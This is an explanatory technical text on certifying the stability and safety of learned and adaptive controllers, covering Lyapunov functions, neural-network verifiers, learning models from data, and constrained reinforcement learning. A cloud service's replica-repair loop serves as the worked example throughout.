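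Doyle's proof was a counterexample with two state variables, of which the controller measures one. Let m be the true effect of an action divided by its modelled effect, so m = 1 if the model is right. Each design in the example is optimal for its model, but the loop is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(gh), where g and h are the gains of the controller and the filter. With moderate settings, gh is about 18, so the loop fails if actions have 6% more effect than expected. Penalising deviations more heavily and assuming larger disturbances raise these gains. If the penalty and the assumed disturbances are both 10,000 times higher, an error of 0.01% is enough to make the loop unstable.

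A learned controller trained to a high score in a simulator can have the same weakness, since the score is computed with m = 1. Doyle advised designers to test the margin of each design separately. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which makes many designs more robust but somewhat less optimal. A remediation loop can be tested by scaling the effect of every action up and down in the model and finding where stability is lost. This test matters even when the controller observes the full state, because the discrete-time optimal controller lacks the generous margins of the continuous-time one.

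### Fitting the equations to data

Engineers rarely know all the coefficients, so they estimate them from recorded data. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume the system's rate of change is A Z(x, u), where Z is a list of known functions, such as x, u and x², and A is a matrix of unknown coefficients. Linear algebra recovers A exactly from noise-free data if the samples vary enough that no function in Z is a linear combination of the others across all samples.

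Data from normal operation often fail that condition. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), where x(t) is the shortfall, and the current controller always applies u(t) = −0.5 x(t). Since the action is always the same multiple of the shortfall, we can recover only the combination a − 0.5b from the records. If the shortfall halves every step, a = 1 with b = 1 and a = 1.5 with b = 2 both fit perfectly. But under a new controller with u(t) = −1.4 x(t), the first model predicts that x shrinks to 40% of its size at each step, while the second predicts that it grows by 30%. More logs from the current controller would not show which model is right. Operators have to vary the actions deliberately, which on a live service means sometimes choosing a repair that the current rule would not.

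A new controller may also enter states that are missing from data collected in advance, as Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Covering every combination of state and action is impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. They instead alternate between running the controller, collecting data and refitting. Model error matters to a Lyapunov proof only through its effect on the rate of change of V, so they learn that effect instead of the full dynamics. For a simulated Segway, this cut the number of unknown functions from four to two. The method assumes that a V suited to the rough model also suits the real machine.

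For a repair loop, the missing states are the emergencies it exists to handle. A service that has never lost more than three replicas at once has no records of losing 20. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, use a bound that makes the problem measurable. Let e be the model's largest error on the recorded data, and δ the greatest distance from any state the loop may reach, together with its action there, to the nearest record. Let L and L′ limit how fast the true system and the model can change from one point to another. The model's error is then at most

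(L + L′) δ + e.

More records from healthy days can improve the fit and so reduce e, but they leave δ unchanged. Deliberately causing failures in a test copy or a small part of the fleet reduces δ.

### What model error costs

A Lyapunov proof can tolerate model error if V falls by more than the error could raise it. Suppose the records cover shortfalls up to 3, and the fitted model, in which the shortfall halves each cycle, is exact in that range. Suppose also that each extra missing replica changes the true next shortfall by at most 1.5. In the model it changes it by 0.5, so the error can grow by 2 for each replica beyond 3. V = x² is then certain to fall only if

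0.5x + 2(x − 3) < x,

which means x < 4. The certified region has shrunk from shortfalls of up to 20 to shortfalls below 4. To certify almost everything up to 20, the records would have to include shortfalls of up to 15.

The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, and the toy service violates it. A shortfall of 20 shrinks to 10, but a shortfall of 21 overloads the service and grows, so one extra failure raises the resulting shortfall by more than 11. This jump would not appear in the logs of a healthy service, so engineers have to know about it from the design or find it by testing to the point of overload.

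A *robust* Lyapunov condition requires V to fall under every model consistent with the data. Hu and colleagues allow for errors in the recorded rates of change, up to a total size described by a matrix Δ, and require

2 V̇(x) + α ‖Δᵀ∇V(x)‖² + (1/α) ‖z(x)‖² < 0

at every x other than the goal. V̇ is the rate of change of V under the fitted model, ∇V is the gradient of V, and z(x) measures how strongly errors in the data affect the prediction at x. The last two terms are never negative, so V̇ must be negative enough to outweigh both. The number α, which is positive, sets the balance between them, and training chooses it along with the controller.

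They certified a neural controller for a simulated inverted pendulum from 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01. Adding samples made certification harder, because their Δ allows the worst error in every sample at once. They could still certify the controller with 1,000 samples, but the region near the goal that they could certify by a separate local argument shrank. The method also needs the right functions in Z. If none of them can describe overload, neither can any model in the set, and the robust condition offers no protection against it.

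Worst cases can be too pessimistic when the uncertain quantity is random. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning*, start from N samples of an uncertain parameter ξ, such as friction in a robot or restart time in a service. They then consider every probability distribution within a distance r of the samples. The distance measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For each state x other than the goal, they require

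P[ V̇(x, ξ) + γ‖x‖ ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − ε

under all those distributions, where γ > 0 sets how fast V must fall and ε is the accepted risk. If r is large enough for the number of samples, the true distribution lies within that distance with high probability.

The radius this requires shrinks slowly when many parameters are uncertain. Halving it takes four times as many samples for one or two parameters, but about a thousand times as many for ten. A larger radius also protects against some kinds of change after deployment. If restart times are measured in steps and r = 0.02, the condition covers a change in which one restart in a thousand takes 20 steps longer, since 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. It does not cover an outage that slows every restart by one step, which is a distance of 1.

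The proof in the paper's first version also has a gap. The condition limits the risk at each state separately, which does not justify Long and colleagues' conclusion that V falls at all states together with nearly the same probability. For example, if ξ has ten equally likely values and each violates the condition at a different state, the condition holds with probability of at least 90% at any given state, yet no value of ξ satisfies it everywhere. A certifier should ask for a bound on the probability that V falls at every state in the region.

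### Too much uncertainty for any controller

Learning the model while the loop runs may seem to avoid these costs, but it can be circular. A fitted approximation is reliable only while the state stays within a bounded range, and showing that the state stays there is the purpose of the stability proof. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, raised this objection and then asked what any controller could achieve, with or without a fitted model. Their system has one variable:

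y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

The noise w is bounded. The function f is unknown, except that |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b| + c for any two states a and b and some constant c. A feedback law may be any rule that computes u(t) from the measurements so far, including any neural network or any algorithm that learns as it runs.

If L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, a single controller keeps y bounded for every such f. If L is at or above that number, then for every controller there is an f that makes y grow without limit.

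The controller that succeeds below the limit finds the earlier state nearest to the current one, uses what followed it to estimate f, and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. Suppose the last step extended that range by s, and the range now has half-width r. The nearest earlier state is at most s away, so the estimate is wrong by at most Ls, ignoring noise and the constant c. In the worst case, the next state lands Ls from the middle and extends the range by Ls − r.

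Suppose y has just moved from 10 to 20, and the range visited is 0 to 20. With L = 2, the worst next states are 30 and 35, and after that the state lands back inside the range. With L = 3 they are 40, 80, 160 and so on, doubling each time. The controller learns something at every step, but the state moves into unexplored territory faster than the controller learns. In general, the worst extensions follow

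s(t+1) = (L + ½) s(t) − L s(t−1),

and they can keep growing without ever changing sign exactly when L is at least 3/2 + √2.

The theorem concerns the worst f in a very large class. Xie and Guo note that most practical systems are not complete black boxes, and they show that extra knowledge, such as a symmetry of f, raises the limit. Shorter time steps also help by lowering L. If a backlog can double in ten seconds, L is 2 for a loop that acts every ten seconds and 4 for one that acts every twenty. The theorem is of little use for replica counts, which cannot leave the range from 0 to 100. A service with no working replicas is still "bounded" under the theorem's definition, so a certifier would need a different property.

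*A limit to the capability of feedback*, by Zhang and Guo, extends the result to systems whose next state depends on several past ones, as it does in a service with delays. This dependence lowers the limit. With two past states, control becomes impossible from about L = 1.8. Control can also fail when the uncertainty is small, if the system is sufficiently nonlinear. Guo considers a system in which only the scale of f is unknown. If f grows like the fourth power of the state or faster, every controller fails with positive probability. Even if the estimate of the scale keeps improving, the system magnifies the remaining error at each step. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, found the same threshold for bounded noise.

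### Adaptive controllers and unmodelled dynamics

Adaptive controllers learn in operation by adjusting their own gains, and by the end of the 1970s control engineers had proved several designs stable from any starting state. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) examined the premises of those proofs in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The discrete-time proofs assumed that the delay was a known, whole number of time steps and that the system's complexity had a known limit. Real systems always have some fast behaviour that the model omits, and always face disturbances.

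The adaptation rule changes the gain for as long as an error remains. A lasting disturbance, even a small constant one, keeps the error from reaching zero, so the gain keeps rising until it excites the dynamics that the model left out, which could make the loop unstable. Certain oscillating commands could cause the same failure without any disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and concluded that engineers could not rely on the published algorithms in practice.

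The replica loop can fail in the same way. For example, it might have a three-step delay, start with K = 0.2, and raise K by 0.0001 x² in each cycle. After a single small fault, the shortfall goes to zero and K stops rising. But if one replica fails in every cycle, the shortfall settles near 1/K, so K keeps rising and passes the stability limit of 0.45 after about 270 cycles, or 45 minutes. For most of that time the loop appears to be improving, because the shortfall falls from about 5 to just over 2.

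One early reply was that sufficiently varied inputs would make the adaptive loop converge quickly enough to tolerate some model error. Rohrs and colleagues accepted this but warned that the tolerance might be extremely small. The variation must also be mostly slow, because fast variation excites the unmodelled dynamics. Supplying this variation on a live service means deliberately disturbing the service for as long as the controller adapts.

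Other researchers changed the adaptation rules. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) runs from Rohrs's example through a series of such modifications to proofs that the state stays bounded under bounded disturbances, and later to guaranteed robustness margins. According to *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, finding quantifiable and practically meaningful margins remained an open problem long after the theory's foundations were laid in the early 1980s. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose states can all be measured. Their method uses projection, which keeps the adapted parameters within a fixed boundary.

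In the replica loop, projection would mean capping the gain K at, say, 0.4. K could then adapt below the cap without crossing the stability limit for a three-step delay. But the engineer has to know the delay to choose the cap. If measurements slow down under load and arrive four steps late, the limit falls to 0.35, and a gain of 0.4 makes the loop unstable.

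## Proving that a learned controller is stable

To prove that a loop with a learned controller is stable, the certifier needs a Lyapunov function V for F, the function that maps each state of the whole loop to the next. A neural controller contains hundreds to billions of fitted numbers, so the certifier can rarely find V by hand. Researchers usually train a second neural network to act as V, then run a program called a verifier to check the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a region. The check applies to the finished controller, regardless of how its designers trained it.

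### Training against counterexamples

The usual procedure alternates between training and checking. Training produces a candidate V, and the verifier searches for a state at which V violates a condition. If it finds one, training resumes with that counterexample added to the data. The cycle ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

The replica loop with a gain of 0.5 and a measurement delay of one step is small enough to work through by hand:

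x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 x(t−1).

The state is the pair (x, y), where x is the current shortfall and y the previous one, so the next state is (x − 0.5y, x).

1. Try V = x² + y². If 20 replicas fail at once, the state is (20, 0). The controller has not yet seen the failure, so the next state is (20, 20), and V rises from 400 to 800. Changing the weights of the two squares can't fix this, because the first square stays the same while the second grows from zero.
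2. Add a product term and try V = 4x² − 2xy + y². From (20, 0), V now falls from 1,600 to 1,200. But from (10, −20), a shortage of 10 just after a surplus of 20, it rises from 1,200 to 1,300.
3. Try V = 2x² − 2xy + y², which equals x² + (x − y)². After one step V is (x − 0.5y)² + (0.5y)², which is exactly half its previous value at every state. No counterexample exists.

This loop is linear, so algebra would have given V directly. With networks inside F, computers have to do both the guessing and the checking. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, describe a typical version. At each sampled state, training adds a penalty of

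max(0, V(F(x)) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero once V falls by at least δ. Training the controller and V together from random starting values often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a linear one, then train V for that controller, and only then adjust both. Every ten rounds of training, a cheap search starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that makes V rise most. This search can find violations but can't show that there are none, so the expensive verifier runs last.

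The network's structure can also guarantee some conditions in advance. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a design that keeps V between two positive multiples of ‖x‖². V is then zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, whatever parameter values training produces, so the verifier only has to check that V falls.

### The conditions and the certified region

Verifiers usually work on a box B, a range for each state variable. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give two conditions for a discrete-time loop. For every state x in B with V(x) ≤ ρ,

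V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and F(x) ∈ B,

where κ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. Every trajectory that starts in B with V ≤ ρ then stays there and converges to the goal. The number κ also supplies the deadline that asymptotic stability lacks. In the delayed replica loop κ is 0.5, so V goes from 800 after a sudden loss of 20 replicas to below 1 after ten cycles, and x² is never larger than V. The shortfall is therefore below one replica from the tenth cycle on.

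The second condition is needed because nobody has checked what happens outside the box B. In the replica loop, B could contain the states in which x and y both lie between −20 and 20, since the equation fails once more than 20 replicas are down. Without the second condition, ρ must be small enough that the whole set V ≤ ρ fits inside B. That limits ρ to 200, which covers sudden losses of up to 10 replicas. With the second condition, ρ can be 800, because V halves at each step, so the square of the next shortfall is at most 400 and the next shortfall is at most 20. The proof then covers sudden losses of up to 20 replicas.

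The last step is to report the largest set of the form V ≤ ρ that passes verification. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) defines this set by the highest level below which V decreases at every state except the goal. A common way to find this level is bisection, with a new verification run for each trial value. The result depends on V as well as the controller, so a small certified region may mean that the loop recovers from few states, or only that training found a poor V.

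Li and colleagues' tutorial extends the conditions to disturbances. The verifier checks that V(F(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w) for every allowed disturbance w, where ψ(w) limits how much the disturbance can add to V. If ψ(w) never exceeds v, the state stays within V ≤ ρ as long as v/κ ≤ ρ and no step leaves the box. For the replica loop without delay, V = x², κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w² satisfy the inequality. With ρ = 400, the rule allows up to 10 failures per cycle, the same limit as the earlier hand calculation. The verifier now has to cover every combination of state and disturbance, so each uncertain quantity adds a dimension to the region it must check.

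### How verifiers cover every state

The simplest method is to check each point on a grid of states. With 100 points per axis, two state variables require 10,000 checks and six require 10¹². At a million checks per second, six variables take about 12 days and twelve take about 32 billion years.

Checking every point on a grid does not prove that V falls at the states between them. That also requires a limit L on how quickly V(F(x)) − V(x) can change with distance. V must then fall at each grid point by more than L times the distance to the farthest state that the point represents. Close to the goal, V hardly falls at all, so no fixed spacing is fine enough there. Most verifiers avoid grids by checking whole sets of states at once.

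**Satisfiability solvers** take the statement "some state in the region breaks the condition" and either find such a state or prove that there is none. The solver dReal accepts functions such as sine and tanh, but works with a small numerical tolerance. If it reports that the statement has no solution, the condition is proved to hold throughout the region. Its other answer, "δ-satisfiable", means only that a slightly loosened statement has a solution, and Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) treat it as inconclusive in *LLM2Cert*.

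**Mixed-integer programs.** Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A mixed-integer program gives each neuron a yes-or-no variable and computes the largest value of V(F(x)) − V(x) in the region. If this maximum is negative, V falls everywhere in the region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli put straight-line bounds around the physical equations, so the computed maximum may be higher than the true one. A negative result still proves that V falls, but the result may be positive even when V falls everywhere. If k neurons can be either on or off in the region, the solver may have to consider up to 2ᵏ combinations.

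**Bound propagation** computes a guaranteed bound on how much V falls across a whole box of states. Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it treats related terms as independent. If x lies between 0 and 20, it puts x − 0.5x between −10 and 20, although the true range is 0 to 10. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead carries linear expressions through the calculation, which preserves the relationship between terms. It still loses accuracy wherever an activation function bends. For a ReLU neuron whose input x ranges from −1 to 1, the best straight line above the output is 0.5x + 0.5, which gives 0.5 at x = 0, where the neuron outputs 0. If the bound is too loose to decide whether V falls throughout the box, the verifier splits the box in two and tries again. In the ReLU example, splitting the input range at 0 makes the bound exact on both halves, because the function is linear on each.

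According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such boxes at once, but the number of boxes can still grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) proposes bounds that use higher derivatives, which take slightly more computation per box but rule out many more boxes.

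**Region enumeration.** A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces, and V is linear on each. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel. V is lowest at a corner of each piece, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The slope of V is constant on each piece, so only the system's own equations are nonlinear in the check that V falls. In one two-variable example, a candidate V with eight neurons divided the region into 16 pieces, ten of which contained violations. Every trajectory of that system still converges, so the violations ruled out only that candidate.

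Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but every known method of proving that none exists can take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Faster hardware and better bounds let people check larger problems, but they don't remove this worst case.

| Verifier | What it handles | Why it may fail to decide | Reported cost |
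|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver (dReal) | General formulas on bounded ranges | Inconclusive "δ-satisfiable" answers, timeouts | 2 minutes to 11 hours, two variables |
| Mixed-integer program | ReLU networks exactly, other equations through linear bounds | Loose bounds, too many undecided neurons | A few minutes including training, two variables |
| Bound propagation (α,β-CROWN) | Most operations found in neural networks | Bounds still too loose when time runs out | 3 to 4 seconds for two variables, 21 hours for four |
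| Proof assistant (Lean) | Exact statements, including unbounded ranges | No proof found in time | About 9 to 11 minutes per certificate for short formulas |

Numerical verifiers have trouble near the goal, where V and its changes are so small that rounding errors can make their signs impossible to determine. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small area around the goal and acknowledge that their result therefore doesn't establish asymptotic stability. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos cover this area with a separate calculation that uses a linear approximation of the system and a limit on its error. For replica counts, leaving the area out is harmless if it is smaller than one replica and the proof shows that the state stays in it once there.

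### What researchers have certified

The largest regions come from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). Zubov's theorem describes a function W that identifies the entire region of attraction. W is 0 at the goal, stays below 1 at every state from which the loop recovers, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. One version adds up a trajectory's deviation from the goal over all future time and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. If the trajectory never returns to the goal, the total is infinite and W is 1.

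Training a network to approximate W shows where the region's edge probably lies, and so which states to train on next. Li and colleagues combine training states from inside and outside the estimated region, and enlarge the training box as trajectories reach further. Random sampling would miss the region almost entirely: for a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the region fills less than 1% of the training box. A second stage then removes counterexamples.

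The paper reports regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than earlier methods achieved, but the kind of evidence changes as the systems grow:

| System | State variables | Region compared with the best earlier one | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path-following car and two others | 2 | 2 to 6 times larger | Formal proof |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 330 times larger | Formal proof, 21 hours |
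| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 380 times larger | Search found no counterexample |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 150,000 times larger | Search found no counterexample |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No earlier result | A million sampled trajectories converged |

The 150,000-fold region is therefore not certified. For that drone, Li and colleagues proved only that trajectories starting in a smaller inner set never leave that set, and the proof took 58 hours. The ratio also looks large partly because it compares volumes in six dimensions, where a region about 7.3 times as wide along every axis has 150,000 times the volume.

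The same paper compares α,β-CROWN with dReal on the two-variable systems. It reports that α,β-CROWN is 40 to 10,000 times faster, although its individual timings show a smallest speedup of about 30 times. The largest speedup was on a proof that took dReal almost 11 hours and α,β-CROWN four seconds. dReal gave no answer on the four-variable cart.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli's experiments suggest that a network isn't always the best choice for V, and that a quadratic function is worth trying first. On a pendulum, their structured network certified a region with an average area of 132, compared with 60 for a quadratic function and 40 for an ordinary network. The verifier could then extend these regions beyond the training box without retraining, to 821, 324 and 194 respectively. But on a path-following car, the extended region averaged 56 for the quadratic function and 24 for the structured network,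 and the quadratic function took less than half the time. Both systems are small, with two state variables and a 177-parameter controller each.

### Certifying a policy that already exists

Many operators will want to certify a policy that someone has already trained for high reward. Such a policy may make things worse for a few steps before they improve, so a V that falls at every step can be hard to find. Long and colleagues use a *generalized Lyapunov function*, which only has to fall on a weighted average over the next M steps:

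(1/M) [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀).

Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1.

With this condition, the first guess, V = x² + y², works for the delayed replica loop. After four steps every deviation is a quarter of its original size, with the opposite sign, so V is a sixteenth of its original value. The condition therefore holds at every state with M = 4 and all the weight on the fourth step. However, the state may temporarily leave the certified region. V still doubles from 400 to 800 in the first step after 20 replicas fail, so an operator with a hard limit on the shortfall needs a separate safety proof.

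The extra steps also give a tighter bound. In the earlier example of a policy that is stable only if its discount factor is above 1/3, the one-step method can prove stability only above 0.81. Looking two steps ahead lowers this threshold to 0.62, and larger values of M bring it closer to 1/3.

Long and colleagues applied the idea to trained policies that swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They built V from the policy's own estimate of future reward plus a trained correction, with M at 15 and 20. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states and all 1,000,000 sampled cart states. They didn't verify these cases exhaustively, which they write remains computationally difficult with trained weights.

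The formal proofs cover only controllers trained together with V, using fixed weights and at most three steps. For the pendulum, going from one step to three increased the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6. For the six-variable drone in discrete time, it grew only from 103.3 to 113.5. Verification took longer with more steps in every case because the verifier had to bound several future states instead of one. For existing policies, the published evidence consists of sampled tests, so an operator who needs a proof may have to retrain the controller.

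### Certificates proposed by language models

Cao and colleagues represent V with a formula rather than a neural network. A language model proposes the formula, along with one for the controller if the system needs it. Satisfiability solvers then spend up to 30 seconds checking each condition they can express. Any condition they can't settle goes to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The language model writes the proof but can't change the statement it has to prove. If a condition fails or remains unproven, the model gets the counterexample or error message and proposes a new formula.

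One of the paper's examples required a proof, covering the whole plane, that a system with a cosine term stays inside a disc. dReal couldn't handle this because it needs bounded ranges, two other solvers don't support cosine, and a fourth ran out of time. Lean rejected the model's first two proofs and accepted the third, which shows that on the edge of the disc the system always moves inward.

The method verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems in stability and safety, compared with 57 using only solvers and 60 using only Lean. Combining the two helps because solvers do better on polynomial systems and Lean does better on the others. Of the 81 final certificates, 41 were for polynomial systems. Solvers alone could confirm all 41 of these but only 18 of the other 40. Lean alone could confirm 34 of those 40, though it took several minutes for each and failed on 11 of the polynomial ones.

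Cao and colleagues also re-examined earlier tools, which had relied on shortcuts such as leaving out the area around the goal. Of the 51 problems that at least one of these tools could attempt, the tools verified 19 under their own rules, but only 11 of those results held when the conditions had to be met exactly. Before accepting a tool's output, a certifier should therefore ask which conditions the tool checked.

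These proofs apply to formulas short enough for a person to read, and they don't certify an existing neural controller. That may be an advantage if a short formula controls the system well enough. Most of the benchmark problems are also small, with 80 of the 105 having four or fewer state variables.

### Sampled tests and probabilistic guarantees

Sampling is attractive because the computation it needs hardly depends on the number of dimensions, but it can miss states where V rises, as Li and colleagues' Zubov experiments show. After the first training stage, every sampled trajectory of the cart converged, yet a targeted search found such states, and the formal proof failed. On the twelve-variable drone, a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches kept finding violations. The controllers may well be stable, but a V that rises at some states doesn't prove it.

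If N random samples contain no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that violations fill less than about 3/N of the region. For a million samples, that bound is three millionths. In two dimensions, a square filling that fraction of the region spans under 0.2% of each axis. In twelve dimensions, a cube spanning a third of every axis fills an even smaller fraction, so a million clean samples can't rule out violations throughout the cube. A power cut or a bad release can also push a service into the same unusual state every time, so the states that outages produce aren't a random sample of the region.

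Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, use statistics designed for worst cases. Their program runs many searches, each moving towards states where V falls least or even rises. It keeps the highest change in V from each batch of searches and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. If the upper confidence limit for that end is below zero, the program accepts V. They applied this method to a system with 500 variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, and they write that exhaustive methods typically fail beyond 20 variables.

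The 99.99% figure depends on the searches having explored the region well enough, which Zanotta and colleagues say a finite run can't generally establish. Their theory also excludes worst cases that form a plateau instead of an isolated peak. In high dimensions, a small error in the fitted shape moves the estimate a long way, because the upper end is far from the distribution's fitted location. For an ordinary smooth peak in 500 dimensions, their formulas put it 250 times the distribution's scale above that location. Such a result is much better evidence than random sampling, but it isn't a proof.

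Probability can also enter because the system itself is random. Su and colleagues define the *p-region of attraction* as the set of states from which the system converges to the goal with probability at least p. If V falls on average at every state with V < c, apart from the goal, their earlier bound on staying in that set also covers convergence, so the p-region includes every state with

V(x) ≤ (1 − p) c.

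In the earlier replica example, a 90% guarantee covers shortfalls of up to 6 and a 50% guarantee covers shortfalls of up to 14. A satisfiability solver checks the average fall at every state, so the proof is exhaustive even though the guarantee is probabilistic. In Zanotta and colleagues' method, by contrast, the system is deterministic and the uncertainty comes from incomplete testing.

Su and colleagues also give a version in which V has to decrease only outside a smaller set around the goal. The system then reaches the smaller set without first leaving the larger one, with the same probability as before. This version fits a service better because replicas keep failing.

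### How far these systems are from a cloud service

The learned controllers in these experiments steer pendulums, carts, cars and drones. The formal stability proofs cover systems with up to four state variables in continuous time and six in discrete time. A service with 100 replicas has 200 variables if the model includes only one queue and one cache level for each. Five totals might be enough instead: replicas down, replicas with cold caches, requests waiting, retries pending and incoming load. But with a measurement delay of three steps, the state has to include the last four values of each total. That makes 20 variables, which Zanotta and colleagues give as the usual limit of exhaustive methods.

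Repairs also come in whole units, unlike the force a motor applies, so a proof for a continuous model may fail once the controller rounds its output. Whole units can help when there are few combinations to check. The delayed replica loop has 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations of current and previous shortfall, and a program could check every one without leaving gaps. Six such counts would give about 10¹² combinations, as many as the six-dimensional grid.

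Overload makes a system's behaviour change suddenly. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the system's equations are smooth, and linear bounds fit poorly across a jump. A service that recovers from a shortfall of 20 but collapses at 21 violates that assumption where the certificate matters most. Engineers who know where the jump is can keep it outside the certified region, as the box in the replica example does.

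The largest difference is that the researchers know the equation of motion for Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum, whereas engineers have to fit a service's equations to data. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and is half a metre long, and its equation fits on one line. For a service, the proof must also cover the model error, for example by treating it as a disturbance. This makes V harder to find and adds dimensions to the check. These methods can therefore handle only narrow loops, such as a small network that sets a single replica count from a few totals and acts only in a range of load that engineers have tested.

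## Training a controller under safety or stability constraints

A verifier can only accept or reject a finished controller, but designers can make acceptance more likely by building the safety or stability requirement into training. When training takes place in a simulator, only the final controller has to meet the requirement. If the controller keeps learning on a live service, every intermediate version must also meet it because each one handles real users' requests. Most training methods provide guarantees only for the final controller, and often only for its average behaviour.

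### A limit on average cost

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, each step brings a reward r. It also brings a separate cost c, such as 1 for an outage and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that achieves the

largest E[ Σ r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ c(t) ] ≤ d,

where the sums run over an episode, such as one day of operation, and d is the budget.

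Suppose a constraint limits outages to an average of d = 0.1 a day. A controller that causes one outage every ten days satisfies it. So does one that causes ten outages on one day in a hundred and none on the other days, although ten outages in a day could ruin a business. The constraint does limit how common bad days are. Because the number of outages is never negative, at most a fraction d/k of days can have k or more. That still permits a hundred outages on one day in a thousand.

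Designers can penalize days with many outages more heavily by setting the cost to the square of the day's outages. A day with ten outages then has a cost of 100, and the same budget of 0.1 permits such a day at most once in a thousand days. Designers can also set the budget to zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive budget suits costs such as wear or energy use but not catastrophic failures, for which no amount is acceptable. With a budget of zero, violations must have probability zero. On live infrastructure, however, some hardware failures cause outages whatever the controller does, so the cost would have to include only outages the controller could have prevented.

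A certifier should also check which starting state the cost limit assumes and whether later costs count in full. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) defines the limit from one given starting state, so a controller that meets it from a healthy start may exceed it if it starts during an incident. Many algorithms also discount future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step every ten seconds, an outage one hour into the episode counts for less than 3% of an immediate one.

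### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms turn the budget into a price λ for each unit of cost. They train the policy to maximise

E[ Σ r(t) ] − λ ( E[ Σ c(t) ] − d ),

and after each round they adjust the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (C − d) ).

Here C is the measured average cost and η is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises while C is above its limit and falls while C is below it.

This rule tends to oscillate. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, explain that once the policy is within the limit, the penalty falls and the reward dominates again, which can push the policy back over the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that oscillation near the limit kept most of the algorithms it compared from finding a consistently safe policy.

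The Lagrange multiplier can oscillate for the same reason as the delayed replica loop. Suppose the policy takes three rounds to respond to a new multiplier, and each unit of the multiplier then lowers the average cost by s. The multiplier's deviation from its correct value follows x(t+1) = x(t) − K x(t−3), the equation of the replica loop with a three-step delay, where K = ηs and η is the multiplier's step size. The multiplier settles only if ηs is below 0.45. Real training doesn't follow this equation exactly, but the same remedies apply. Some algorithms damp the oscillation by making the multiplier respond to the current error and its trend as well as to the accumulated error.

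A Lagrangian method that converges still guarantees little about safety during training because, as Chow and colleagues point out, its policy is safe only in the limit. Wagner and colleagues describe another difficulty when the allowed cost is zero. The average cost can't be below zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease. If it starts too high, the policy may stay overcautious for the rest of training.

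### Violations during and after training

Researchers usually test these methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for running or reaching goals and incur cost for touching hazards or breaking a speed limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the benchmark is designed around budgets for average total cost. The usual budget is 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps.

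Liu and colleagues compared methods on eight of these tasks, with 500 test episodes per method and task. A standard Lagrangian method's average cost exceeded the limit on four of the eight, and was 195 on one of them. Their own method adds a second penalty weight that doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe. For each training example, it tries small random changes to the action, picks one with a lower predicted violation, and trains the policy towards it. Both versions of this method had average costs below 25 on all eight tasks.

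Those averages include some episodes that exceeded the cost budget of 25. On a task in which a simple robot moves between goals, one version had a mean cost of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7. If every episode had stayed within the budget, the standard deviation could have been at most 12.5 with that mean.

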